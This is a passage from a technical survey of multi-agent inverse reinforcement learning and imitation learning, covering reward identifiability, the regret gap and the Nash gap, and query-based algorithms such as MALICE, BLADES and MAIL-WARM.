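In a Markov game, the values $V_i(s)$ are unknown as well. For a single agent, the known solution is to observe the agent in two environments with different dynamics but the same reward. The equations for both environments contain that reward, so subtracting one set from the other removes it and leaves a linear system in the $2|S|$ unknown values. If the matrix of this system has rank $2|S|-1$, the values are determined up to one constant, and so is the reward.

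Freihaut and Ramponi observe that with several agents, changing the partner's policy changes the dynamics an agent faces, so the observer may not need a new environment. However, their theorem requires the agent's *average* reward to be the same with both partners. This condition is demanding, because a new partner will normally change the average if the partner's action affects the reward directly. In the stag hunt, the average advantage of stag is −2.76 with one partner and −1 with the other, so the theorem does not apply, even though observing the agent with both partners reveals the answer.

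They can also identify a full reward function, beyond its average, if it splits into a part that depends on the agent's own action and a part that depends on the partner's:

$$r_1(s,a,b)=f(s,a)+g(s,b).$$

Two environments that satisfy a similar rank condition then determine the reward up to a constant. But the assumption makes the advantage of stag over hare the same whatever the partner does, so it excludes the stag hunt, the merging game, and any other game in which the right action depends on what the partner is doing at that moment.

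### Assuming that agents care about each other

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make a different assumption about structure. Each of the $n$ agents has an intrinsic reward $u_i$ for its own actions, and also cares to some degree about the intrinsic rewards of the rest:

$$r_i(s,a)=u_i(s,a_i)+\frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}u_k(s,a_k).$$

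The altruism weight $w_i$ is zero for a selfish agent, positive for a kind one and negative for a hostile one. The formula covers pure conflict, where every weight is −1 and the rewards sum to zero, and pure teamwork, where every weight is $n-1$ and all the agents share the same reward.

Recordings of one group identify the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping, even if the observer knows the weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore watch the same agents in different groups. For example, three agents can play in three different pairs. An agent faces different dynamics with each partner, but its intrinsic reward and weight stay the same. If every agent appears in two groups that differ enough (again a rank condition), the intrinsic rewards can be identified up to a constant, whether or not the observer knows the weights. Adding a single agent to a group can be enough, because in the best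 case three different groups satisfy the condition for every agent.

Separating an agent's intrinsic aims from its social ones matters for building a helpful assistant. In the experiments, attempts to produce altruistic behaviour from rewards that mixed the two could produce adversarial policies instead. This might happen, for example, if a hostile cook's inferred reward includes the wish to get in a colleague's way, because an assistant that promotes that reward will obstruct the colleague too.

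The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent gives the same weight to the rewards of everyone it meets. It also assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. In a single round of the stag hunt, a hunter's choice then has no effect on the partner's reward, so even a very kind hunter would choose exactly as a selfish one does. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest representing such interactions in the state. For example, the next state could include the catch, and the hunters could be rewarded there. This works when actions have visible consequences, but it makes the state larger, and the observer has to know which consequences to include. Their analysis also assumes that the quantal response equilibrium is unique, but the stag hunt can have more than one.

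### Inferring one payoff rule from agents that are still learning

Sometimes the agents' rewards come from an outside rule rather than their own tastes, such as a system of tolls for drivers or a bonus scheme for workers on a platform. An and Du call such a rule a *mechanism*, a single function from everyone's actions to everyone's payoffs, and infer the whole function. They represent it as a neural network, so they don't need the kind of formula that Goktas and colleagues assume. They get the extra information from watching agents that have not yet reached an equilibrium.

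An and Du assume that each agent keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action. After each round, the agent moves its scores towards what each action would have earned against the others' latest choices, and then picks its next action at random, with better scores more likely:

$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(a_i)+\alpha\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \pi_i(a_i)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q_i(a_i)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ serves as the rationality parameter, and $u_i$ is the payoff under the candidate mechanism. The paper's version also allows for some random exploration. The method adjusts the mechanism to maximize the probability of the recorded action sequences.

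The stag hunt shows why learners are informative. Hunters with $\alpha=\beta=1$ respond only to the partner's last choice. A hunter goes for stag with probability 73% if the partner went for stag in the previous round, and 4.7% if the partner went for hare. The log-odds are exactly +1 and −3, the two advantages that could not be separated when the hunters were in equilibrium. They can be separated here because the recordings show how each hunter's choices depend on what the other did.

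An and Du prove that payoff differences are identifiable under a response model of this type. Any part of an agent's payoff that depends only on the others' actions never affects its choice, so that part can't be identified. In simulations of tolls, subsidies and other mechanisms, their method reliably recovered the identifiable differences, and training still converged with a hundred participants.

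In those simulations, the agents learned by the kind of rule the method assumes, and the method requires the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as inputs. The rule also assumes that agents find out what they would have earned from actions they did not take, but a driver who never tries the toll road may not find this out. If real agents learn in some other way, fitting this rule to them could fail as badly as fitting MA-AIRL's model to the independent hunters.

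## Is an exact copy good enough when agents can change their behaviour?

An imitation learner avoids the ambiguity of inferred rewards, because matching the demonstrators' occupancy measure preserves every agent's return. But the returns are preserved only as long as every agent follows the learned policy.

Tang and colleagues' navigation app learns from an older version's recommendations. Some drivers may follow its advice automatically, while others may check whether ignoring it would get them home sooner.

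### Measuring the copy

Write $\sigma_E$ for the old app's policy for recommending joint actions and $\sigma$ for the new app's. If everyone obeys, driver $i$'s return is $J_i(\sigma_E)$ with the old app and $J_i(\sigma)$ with the new one. The value gap is the loss of the driver who suffers most from the change:

$$\max_i\big(J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big).$$

A deviation $\phi_i$ is a rule for disobeying. It takes the state and the action recommended to driver $i$, and gives the action that the driver takes instead. Let $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ be the driver's return when everyone else still obeys. Regret is the most that any driver can gain in this way:

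$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big(J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big).$$

Always obeying is one of the rules, so regret is never negative. It is zero exactly when the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. The regret gap is $\mathcal{R}(\sigma)-\mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)$, so a gap of zero means that drivers have no more reason to disobey the new app than they had to disobey the old one. If a driver could already gain by ignoring the old app's advice, a gap of zero means that a driver can gain just as much by ignoring the new app's.

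When agents choose independently, an agent's own recommendation contains no information about what the others will do. A deviation is then simply another policy, and regret becomes the Nash gap:

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\pi_i'}\big(J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi)\big).$$

(In two-player zero-sum games, some papers add the two players' gains instead of taking the larger.)

None of this matters with a single agent, which can deviate to any policy. Its regret is therefore the best possible return minus its own. Subtracting the demonstrator's regret from the learner's cancels the best possible return and leaves the value gap.

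With several agents, the value gap and the regret gap can disagree in both directions. Suppose the demonstrators in the stag hunt always hunt stag and the learned policies always hunt hare. Both are equilibria, so the regret gap is zero, but each hunter earns 3 instead of 4, a value gap of 1. Tang and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the regret gap is zero for *every* possible reward. Their proof uses a reward of −1 for one joint action in one state and zero for everything else. Any agent can avoid the penalty by choosing a different action, so the regret is how often the joint action occurs. Equal regrets under all such rewards therefore imply equal occupancy measures, and so equal returns.

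The other direction causes more trouble, because equal occupancy measures do not force equal regrets.

### What the recordings leave out

A driver's gain from disobeying the new app splits into three parts:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)=\big(J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)\big)+\big(J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E)\big)+\big(J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big).$$

In a made-up example, a driver's commute takes 30 minutes with either the old or the new app if everyone follows its directions. With the old app, ignoring the directions and cutting through the town centre would take 34 minutes, because the app would keep sending other cars there. The new app learned from recordings in which no driver ever did this. When a driver does, the new app happens to send the other cars elsewhere, so the trip takes 22 minutes.

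| Comparison | Minutes gained |
|---|---|
| Cutting through with the new app instead of the old | 34 − 22 = 12 |
| Cutting through instead of obeying, with the old app | 30 − 34 = −4 |
| Obeying the old app instead of the new | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Total gain from disobeying the new app | 8 |

Matching the recordings produces the zero. The −4 comes from the old app, so no learner can change it. The only difficulty is the 12, which depends on what the old app would have told everyone else after a turn that nobody took.

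Regret measures only what a driver gains by disobeying. If the diverted cars now queue somewhere else, regret does not include their delay.

### When everyone obeys

Tang and colleagues analyse two single-agent methods applied to the joint policy of obedient agents. Joint cloning fits the joint policy to the recordings. Joint inverse reinforcement learning (joint IRL) repeatedly chooses the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform the learner, then trains the joint policy on that reward. It returns only the policy, not the reward, so it is closer to adversarial imitation than to methods that recover rewards for later planning.

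If joint cloning's average error on the demonstrators' states is at most $\epsilon$, its value gap over $H$ steps is at most of order $\epsilon H^2$. If joint IRL matches the demonstrators' return to within $\epsilon$ per step under every candidate reward, its value gap is at most of order $\epsilon H$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, these bounds are 100 and 1, ignoring constants. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value gap can never exceed 200, so the bound for cloning is weak.

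The difference arises because joint IRL runs its policy in the environment during training. If a mistake leads the group into an unfamiliar situation, the mismatch shows up and training can correct it. With a cloned policy, the consequences of mistakes appear only after training.

The comparison makes IRL look somewhat better than it is. The two errors are different quantities, and reducing the second to 0.01 requires a simulator and a lot of computation. Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic bound is also too pessimistic for demonstrators who never randomise. Still, with obedient agents, both methods bring the value gap to zero as their errors approach zero.

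### A perfect copy with a large regret

Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the copy is exact but the regret gap nearly equals the number of steps in the game. Two agents share every reward, and each has actions 1, 2 and 3. The pair (2, 1) means that agent 1 takes action 2 while agent 2 takes action 1. From the start state $s_0$, the agents can end up on a lower road, where the reward is always 0, or on an upper road, where it is 1 at every step. They can reach the upper road only through the state $s_1$.

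| State | Demonstrators | Learner | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) leads to $s_1$, and any other pair to the lower road |
| $s_1$ | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) leads to the upper road, but agent 1 can't get there alone if agent 2 takes action 3 |
| Lower road | any | same as demonstrators | 0 per step until the end |
| Upper road | any | same as demonstrators | 1 per step until the end |

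The demonstrators play (1, 1) at the start and spend the rest of the game on the lower road. The learner does the same, so the two occupancy measures are identical. The policies differ only at $s_1$, which neither the demonstrators nor the learner ever visit.

Now suppose agent 1 takes action 2 whenever it is told to take action 1. The first pair of actions becomes (2, 1), which takes the agents to $s_1$. The demonstrators' coordinator would tell agent 2 to take action 3 there, which blocks the upper road. Agent 1 gains nothing, so the demonstrators' regret is zero. The learner instead tells agent 2 to take action 1. Agent 1 takes action 2 again, and the pair (2, 1) puts both agents on the upper road from the third step to the last. The learner's regret is $H-2$, or 98 in a game of 100 steps.

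More recordings wouldn't change this, because they all show the same trip along the lower road, and neither would more practice with agents who obey.

Both agents in this example share the reward, so agent 1's disobedience is worth 98 to agent 2 as well, and both prefer the outcome that the "failed" copy allows. The example proves that a perfect copy can leave a strong incentive to disobey, but it doesn't show that disobeying harms anyone.

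*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), by Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, points out that a learner who knew the game's transitions could avoid this problem. It would choose action 3 at $s_1$, because that action brings the agents back to familiar states even if one of them deviates.

### Games in which no amount of recording helps

*Learning Equilibria from Data* uses a zero-sum game to show that this workaround fails. The demonstrators' opening moves lead to a draw. If either player opens differently, the game moves to a state that the demonstrators never visit. Each player has at least three actions there, including a safe one that forces a draw whatever the opponent does. If the first player takes any other action, the second player has a reply that wins 1 at every later step.

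The recordings are the same whichever action is safe, so the learner's policy in the unvisited state can't depend on which one is. Suppose there are three actions, and so three versions of the game, each with a different safe action. The learner's probabilities for the three actions add up to one, so in at least one version it plays the safe action no more than a third of the time. In that version, an opponent can go to the unvisited state and win at least two times in three. The Nash gap is therefore of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest order possible.

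Knowing the transitions doesn't help here. Every pair of actions leads to a different new state, and the learner has no way to tell which of these are wins. (In the printed construction, the safe action is also the demonstrators' opening move, which would give it away. The argument needs the opening to be the same in every version, and the game is easily changed to make it so.)

The opponent in this game takes no risk, since leaving the recorded path leads to a draw even against the demonstrators. Copying can also fail when leaving the path would be a mistake against the demonstrators, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows with a game of only three states. Player 2 chooses whether to enter a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. Against the demonstrators, player 2 does better to stay out, so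 the recordings don't show how player 1 should play there. Against a learner who has to guess, entering can benefit player 2. Whatever the learner does with the recordings, there is a game of this kind in which its expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$. That is only 1.65 for 100 steps, but it grows with the length of the game and doesn't shrink with more data.

Both results apply to every learner that has only recordings, including one that infers rewards and then computes an equilibrium. Unlike a cloned policy, such a learner has a basis for choosing an action in an unvisited state. But fitting rewards to one equilibrium does little to constrain them in these states, so the choice depends on the learner's assumptions.

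Some assumptions about unvisited states are reasonable, though. In these games, nothing connects an unvisited state to a visited one, but in a road network, a junction that no recorded driver reached may look much like a hundred others. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which an agent's rewards and transitions are linear in known features of its state and action while the others follow the demonstrators' policies. Its guarantee for cloning allows a deviation to lead to new states, as long as the recordings cover the features it leads to.

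The features must still capture the differences that matter between states and actions. If every state and action had the same features, the recordings would cover them perfectly, but the learner could not represent a preference for one action over another. Shared features don't automatically favour reward inference or cloning, because both can use them.

### Full coverage and the end of IRL's advantage

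Suppose instead that the demonstrators visit every state at least occasionally. Joint cloning and joint IRL then both have guarantees on the regret gap, and Tang and colleagues find that the guarantees are the same:

$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma)-\mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,u\,H}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ is the share of time the demonstrators spend in the state they visit least. The shares for all states add up to one, so $\beta$ is at most one divided by the number of states.

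The constant $u$ bounds how much one joint action can change an agent's return if the demonstrators' recommendations resume immediately afterwards, even while one agent keeps deviating. If a mistake such as a wrong turn delays a driver by a minute, $u$ is small. If it causes a crash that ruins the rest of the trip, $u$ can be of order $H$, which makes the bound quadratic in $H$ again.

To see where $1/\beta$ comes from, imagine a side road where the demonstrators spend 1% of their time. The learner copies them perfectly everywhere else, but on the side road it gives the other drivers a wrong recommendation 10% of the time. Its average error is $0.01\times0.1=0.001$. Say that each wrong recommendation is worth 1 to whoever is on the side road. Over 100 steps, an obedient driver spends one step there and gains 0.1. A driver who always takes the side road gains 10, which is what $\epsilon uH/\beta$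 gives for these numbers. (This example is an illustration, not a published one. The game that Tang and colleagues use to show that their bound is tight visits its rare states less often than their definition of $\beta$ allows, but the side road stays within it.)

Joint IRL can make the same mistake. Its practice runs contain only obedient drivers, who also spend 1% of their time on the side road, so the error barely changes the occupancy measure. Tang and colleagues prove that if joint IRL matches the occupancy measure to within $\epsilon$, its policy can have a cloning error of up to $2\epsilon$, and the bound for cloning then applies. Practice protects a learner from the consequences of its own errors, but this problem begins with another agent's choice.

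| | Value gap, everyone obeys | Regret gap, every state visited | Regret gap, some states unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cloning | $\epsilon H^2$ | $\epsilon uH/\beta$ | up to order $H$, even if $\epsilon=0$ |
| Joint IRL | $\epsilon H$ | $\epsilon uH/\beta$ | up to order $H$, even if $\epsilon=0$ |

So the main theoretical reason for preferring IRL to cloning in the single-agent setting no longer holds once agents can deviate. This result concerns IRL as a way of matching behaviour. It is not an argument against planning with the inferred rewards, although their ambiguity is a problem for that approach.

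The shared guarantee is also weak. In a game with 10,000 states, $\beta$ is at most 0.0001. With $u=1$, $H=100$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is at least 10,000, even though no agent's return can vary by more than 200. The error would have to be below one in a million to bring the bound below 1. Two algorithms by Tang and colleagues, MALICE and BLADES, remove the factor $1/\beta$ by training against deviations. BLADES does this with the help of a demonstrator who answers questions.

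### Matching too little, and measuring the result

Full coverage, where the demonstrators visit every state, does help a learner that matches exactly how often each joint action occurs in each state. Bergerault and colleagues note that the learner's policies are then the same as the demonstrators' in every state, so if the demonstrators were at a Nash equilibrium, the learner is too.

It is not enough to match how often the agents visit each state, which is all that a learner could do with, say, tracking data that show positions but not actions. Bergerault and colleagues give a cooperative game with three states and two actions. The game starts in each state with equal probability. The demonstrators always choose the same action as each other and earn 2/3 per step on average. The learned policies always choose different actions, and each agent earns −1. Both pairs nevertheless spend a third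 of their time in each state. If agent 2 switched to the demonstrators' action, it would restore the demonstrators' behaviour, so the Nash gap is at least

$$\frac{2/3-(-1)}{1-\gamma}=\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma},$$

or about 167 when $\gamma=0.99$. Unlike the earlier examples, this one doesn't depend on disobedience. The value gap is just as large, so obedient agents would suffer too.

In practice a learner never matches exactly, so it would be useful to know what its error implies about the Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even the best case, the smallest Nash gap that any policy with a given matching error can have, is PPAD-hard to compute. This holds even when the game is fully known and each of two players makes a single decision. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and computing a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in it. Researchers believe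 that these hardest problems have no efficient algorithm.

This result concerns all the policies that share one error figure. If the game is known, evaluating one particular policy is much easier, because it only requires holding the other agents' policies fixed and solving a single-agent problem for each agent in turn. *Learning Equilibria from Data* computes exploitability this way in its experiments. However, an imitation learner usually doesn't know the rewards, so it can't run this check on its own policy.

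### When copying is enough

Copying is safer if no agent's best policy depends on what the others do. A driver whose quickest way home is the same in any traffic has a *dominant strategy*. If every demonstrator's policy is dominant, Bergerault and colleagues prove that a cloned joint policy for $n$ agents satisfies

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the cloning error of the worst-copied agent. The bound goes to zero with the error and needs no coverage. However badly the others have learned their parts, an agent can do no better than play its own demonstrator's policy, so mistakes in unvisited states never tempt it to go there.

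The required precision is still high. With two agents and $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing a Nash gap of at most 1 requires a cloning error of at most 0.000025. Assuming a dominant-strategy equilibrium also excludes games in which the best action depends on what the other agent does, such as the merging game and the stag hunt.

Bergerault and colleagues relax the assumption with a function $\delta$. If the others' policies change by at most $\epsilon$ on the states that the demonstrators visit, an agent's best response there changes by at most $\delta(\epsilon)$. The bound becomes

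$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}+\delta(\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominant strategies correspond to $\delta=0$, and the largest possible value is 2, where the bound is uninformative. In the game with the two roads, $\delta$ is positive even at zero error, because the learner's mistake at $s_1$ changes agent 1's best response at the start. Full coverage doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$ either. In another example from the paper, the demonstrators visit every state, yet a tiny cloning error in one rarely visited state reverses another agent's best response everywhere.

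They argue that entropy regularisation should help, because agents rewarded for randomness adjust gradually instead of switching all at once. This makes the bound more plausible for agents who follow something like quantal response. But using the bound requires a value for $\delta$, and finding one takes knowledge of the game that the recordings may not provide.

The value gap remains the right measure when the learner controls every agent, as in traffic simulation or a robot team that runs one learned joint policy. It is also reasonable for an app whose users follow its advice out of habit. Joint IRL keeps its advantage in these settings, at least when a simulator is available and the horizon is long.

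The Nash gap is the natural choice for opponents in a competition, since an opponent will look for the states that the learner never saw. The regret gap fits better for a coordinator of people with their own interests. But neither measure covers agents who leave the recorded path by accident. If a robot's wheel jams and its team ends up in an unvisited state, nobody has gained by deviating, and the team's resulting mistakes count towards neither the value gap nor the regret.

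## What extra data or access makes learned policies robust to deviation?

A learner can respond well to a deviation only if it has some basis for choosing actions in the states the deviation leads to. The recorded demonstrations may include those states. If they don't, the learner can query the demonstrators or assume that unvisited states resemble visited ones. Most of the theory covers two-player zero-sum games in which the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium.

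### When recordings are enough

The recordings keep a copy accurate only in states that the demonstrators visited, but an opponent who trains to beat it can steer the game elsewhere. *Learning Equilibria from Data* measures this mismatch with the *single policy deviation concentrability coefficient*:

$$C(\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi_1\in\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_2)}\max_s\frac{d_{\pi_1,\pi_{E,2}}(s)}{d_{\pi_E}(s)}+\max_{\pi_2\in\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_1)}\max_s\frac{d_{\pi_{E,1},\pi_2}(s)}{d_{\pi_E}(s)}.$$

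Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned joint policy, $\mathrm{BR}$ is the set of best responses, and $d(s)$ is the share of time that a pair of policies spends in state $s$, with later visits discounted. For the first ratio, the policy that best exploits the learned player 2 plays against *demonstrator* 2. The ratio is the time this pair spends in a state divided by the time the demonstrators spend there, taken at the state where it is largest. If the pair spends 20% of its time in that state and the demonstrators spend 1%, the ratio is 20. If the demonstrators never visit that state, the ratio is infinite.

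The demonstrator appears in the formula because of how the proof compares the copy with the original. An exploiter's extra return from facing the copy is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of the differences between the two policies, taken over the states that the exploiter and the *original* would visit. The recordings keep the average difference small over the demonstrators' states. Moving to the exploiter's states can multiply that average by at most the ratio. For cloning from $N$ recordings, this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

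$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\pi)\le C(\hat\pi)\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A_{\max}|\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|A_{\max}|$ is the larger of the players' numbers of actions, and the Nash gap adds the two players' gains. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of recordings that guarantees a gap of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$N=\frac{64\,C(\hat\pi)^2\,|S|\,|A_{\max}|\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

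Doubling $C$ therefore quadruples the data required. The theorem implies this squared dependence, and Freihaut and colleagues include the square when they restate the result, but the paper's summary table omits it.

The formula is more useful for seeing how the need for data grows than for planning a study. With ten states, three actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=2$, its smallest possible value, the formula gives about 280 billion recordings for a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number of agents is less of a problem, because with more than two players the bound grows with the sum of their numbers of actions rather than the product, which is the number of joint actions.

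A learner can't check whether its own $C$ is small, because finding a best response requires the rewards. *Learning Equilibria from Data* suggests that with unlimited data $C(\hat\pi)$ becomes $C(\pi_E)$, which counts only best responses to the demonstrators. Freihaut and colleagues show that a finite $C(\pi_E)$ is not enough. In their three-state matching-pennies game, $C(\pi_E)$ leaves out the deviation that beats a bad copy, because that deviation would be a mistake against the demonstrators. The relevant quantity is $C_{\max}$, the largest value of $C$ over all pairs of policies.

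They also prove that any method that uses only recordings needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The proof uses two versions of the game whose matching-pennies rewards differ by about $\varepsilon$. Telling the versions apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of the matching-pennies state, which the demonstrators reach only about once in $C_{\max}$ runs. Cloning needs on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ recordings, so no other method that uses only recordings, including those that infer rewards, can improve on its dependence on $\varepsilon$ without further assumptions.

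Experiments in *Learning Equilibria from Data* show the effect of $C$ in a seven-state game with two equally good openings, only one of which passes through the critical state. When each demonstrator chose the opening through the critical state half the time, $C$ was small and cloning needed less data than an algorithm that questions the demonstrators. When they chose it once in 10,000 games, $C$ was about 10,000. When they never chose it, $C$ was infinite and cloning failed completely, even with 100,000 recorded samples. Recording several equilibria would therefore help a great deal.

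### Reweighting rare states

If the demonstrators visit every state at least occasionally, the recordings include their actions in each one, but ordinary cloning gives rare states hardly any weight. In the side-road example, the demonstrators spend 1% of their time on that road, so a 10% error rate there adds only 0.001 to the average error.

MALICE, one of Tang and colleagues' two algorithms, weights each recorded state by how often a deviation would lead there:

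$$\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\sigma_E}}\!\left[\frac{d_{\hat\sigma,\phi_i}(s)}{d_{\sigma_E}(s)}\;\ell\big(\sigma_E(s),\sigma(s)\big)\right].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how much the new coordinator $\sigma$ differs from the demonstrators' coordinator $\sigma_E$ in a state, and $\hat\sigma$ is the coordinator from the previous round. For the driver who always takes the side road, the weight is 100 and the weighted error is $0.01\times100\times0.1=0.1$, which is large enough for the mistake to affect training.

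In each round, the learner finds the weights by simulating the current coordinator with every possible deviation. It then chooses the coordinator that does best on the losses from all rounds so far, which limits the influence of the latest weights. If the final weighted error is at most $\epsilon$, the regret gap is at most of order $\epsilon uH$, where $u$ is again the most that one joint action can change an agent's return.

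Unlike the bound for joint cloning, this one has no factor $1/\beta$, but that difference overstates MALICE's advantage. In the side-road example both bounds come to 10, because the weighting has moved the factor of 100 into $\epsilon$. MALICE does improve on joint cloning in that a small training loss now guarantees a small regret gap. Rare states still require a lot of data, because a state that makes up 1% of the recordings is seldom sampled, and a weight of 100 magnifies any sampling error. Tang and colleagues don't calculate how many recordings MALICE needs.

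### Asking about every deviation

BLADES, their other algorithm, doesn't require the demonstrators to have visited every state, but the learner must be able to ask them what they would do anywhere. It extends DAgger, a single-agent method in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the states it reaches. BLADES works as follows:

1. Clone the recordings to get a first coordinator.
2. For every agent and every deviation, run the current coordinator with that agent deviating.
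3. Ask the demonstrators for their recommendation in each state that these runs reach.
4. Update the coordinator to reduce its error under the worst deviation, using the answers from all rounds, and return to step 2.

In the game with two roads, one of these runs reaches the unvisited state $s_1$. The learner learns from the demonstrators' answer there to block the upper road, which reduces its regret to zero. In general, the regret gap is at most of order $\epsilon uH$, with $\epsilon$ now measured over the states that deviations reach.

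Both algorithms have to try a huge number of deviations. A deviation specifies an action for every combination of state and recommendation, so an agent with three actions in a game with ten states has $3^{30}$ of them, or about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues call the algorithms efficient because each round is a convex optimisation problem, but *Learning Equilibria from Data* points out that the loop over deviations takes time exponential in the number of states. The loop would be short if only a few deviations were plausible, such as always avoiding toll roads. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to later work.

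### Looking for the most damaging deviation

An opponent who wants to win will play only the deviations that give them the highest reward, so the learner could prepare for those alone. MAIL-BRO, from *Learning Equilibria from Data*, does this with a *best-response oracle*, a procedure that takes one player's policy and returns a policy that does as well as possible against it.

In each round, the oracle provides an opponent for the current learned policy of player 1. The two play, the learner picks a state from the run at random, and demonstrator 1 answers with an action $a_E$ for that state. The learner then shifts probability towards the answer:

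$$\pi_1(a\mid s)\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(\mathbf 1[a=a_E]-\pi_1(a\mid s))\big)}{\text{sum of the same expression over all actions}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\mathbf 1[a=a_E]$ is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for the rest. The same happens for player 2. After the last round, the method returns the policies from a round chosen at random, because the guarantee concerns the average over rounds.

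The number of questions needed to reach an average Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The proof bounds the square of the average Nash gap by the average squared difference between the learned and demonstrated policies, which is of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. The gap therefore shrinks only as $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

The difficulty is where to get the oracle, since somebody who knows the rewards would have to train the opponents.

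MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the most damaging opponent with one trained to lead the game into states where the learned policy differs most from the demonstrator's. The opponent's reward is the squared difference $\lVert\pi_{E,1}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)\rVert^2$. If this opponent can't find large differences, no opponent can, so the learner is safe whatever the real rewards are.

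The learner doesn't know the squared difference, since it doesn't know the demonstrator's policy, but it can estimate it by asking the same question twice. If the two answers in state $s$ are $a$ and $a'$, the estimate is

$$\mathbf 1[a=a']-2\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+\sum_{b}\pi_1(b\mid s)^2.$$

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the first of two actions and the learner picks each half the time. The demonstrator's answers always agree, so the estimate is $1-1+0.5=0.5$, which is the true squared difference. If the learner also always takes the first action, the estimate is $1-2+1=0$. If the demonstrator randomises, a single estimate can be wrong, but the estimates are right on average.

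MURMAIL has to train a new exploring opponent for each player in each round, and every training step requires answers from a demonstrator. The total number of questions is of order

$$\frac{|S|^4|A_{\max}|^5}{(1-\gamma)^{12}\,\varepsilon^8},$$

so halving the Nash gap takes 256 times as many. Computation, at least, grows only polynomially. In the seven-state game, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap even where $C$ was infinite.

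### Exploring once and then cloning

Freihaut and colleagues removed most of this burden by separating exploration from imitation. In their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, demonstrator 2 plays live while player 1 learns a policy for reaching each state at each time step. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 for being in the chosen state at the chosen time and 0 otherwise, regardless of the real game's rewards. The learner then collects new runs in which player 1 follows one of these policies at random, and clones demonstrator 2 from those runs. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

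Exploration needs to happen only once because its targets don't depend on what the learner has learned. The method covers every state that an opponent could reach with non-negligible probability. In these states, no deviation visits any state-action pair more than $2|S||A|H$ times as often as the new runs do. A coefficient that may have been infinite is therefore finite, so ordinary cloning works.

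The number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is the best possible even for a game with a single state. (The published total leaves out the demonstrators' answers during the initial training. These grow only as $1/\varepsilon$, so they matter less as the required precision increases.)

| Method | Access it needs | Growth in demonstrator data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings with finite $C_{\max}$ | $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Counting actions |
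| MALICE | Recordings of every state, simulator | No result | Exponential in number of states |
| BLADES | Simulator, answers in any state | No result | Exponential in number of states |
| MAIL-BRO | Simulator, answers, best-response oracle | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | Polynomial |
| MURMAIL | Simulator, answers | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | Polynomial |
| MAIL-WARM | Simulator, answers during live play | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial |

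Freihaut and colleagues compared three of these methods in a race between two agents on a three-by-three grid. The first to reach the top right corner gets 1 and the other gets −1. As data increased, cloning's Nash gap levelled off at a substantial value. The gap was smaller when the recordings mixed several equilibria, which cover more states. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept reducing the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions to the expert. However, the game has only 72 states, and MAIL-WARM's bound grows with the cube of the number of states.

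### Learning about unvisited states from similar ones

Larger games require some way to apply an answer from one state to others. In Viano and colleagues' linear Markov games, the recordings need to cover only the features that a deviation leads to. With $\varphi(s,a)$ for the $d$ features of a state and action, and $\bar\varphi$ for their average under the deviation, the measure of coverage is

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi},\qquad \Lambda=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\varphi(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)^\top\big]+\text{a small multiple of the identity}.$$

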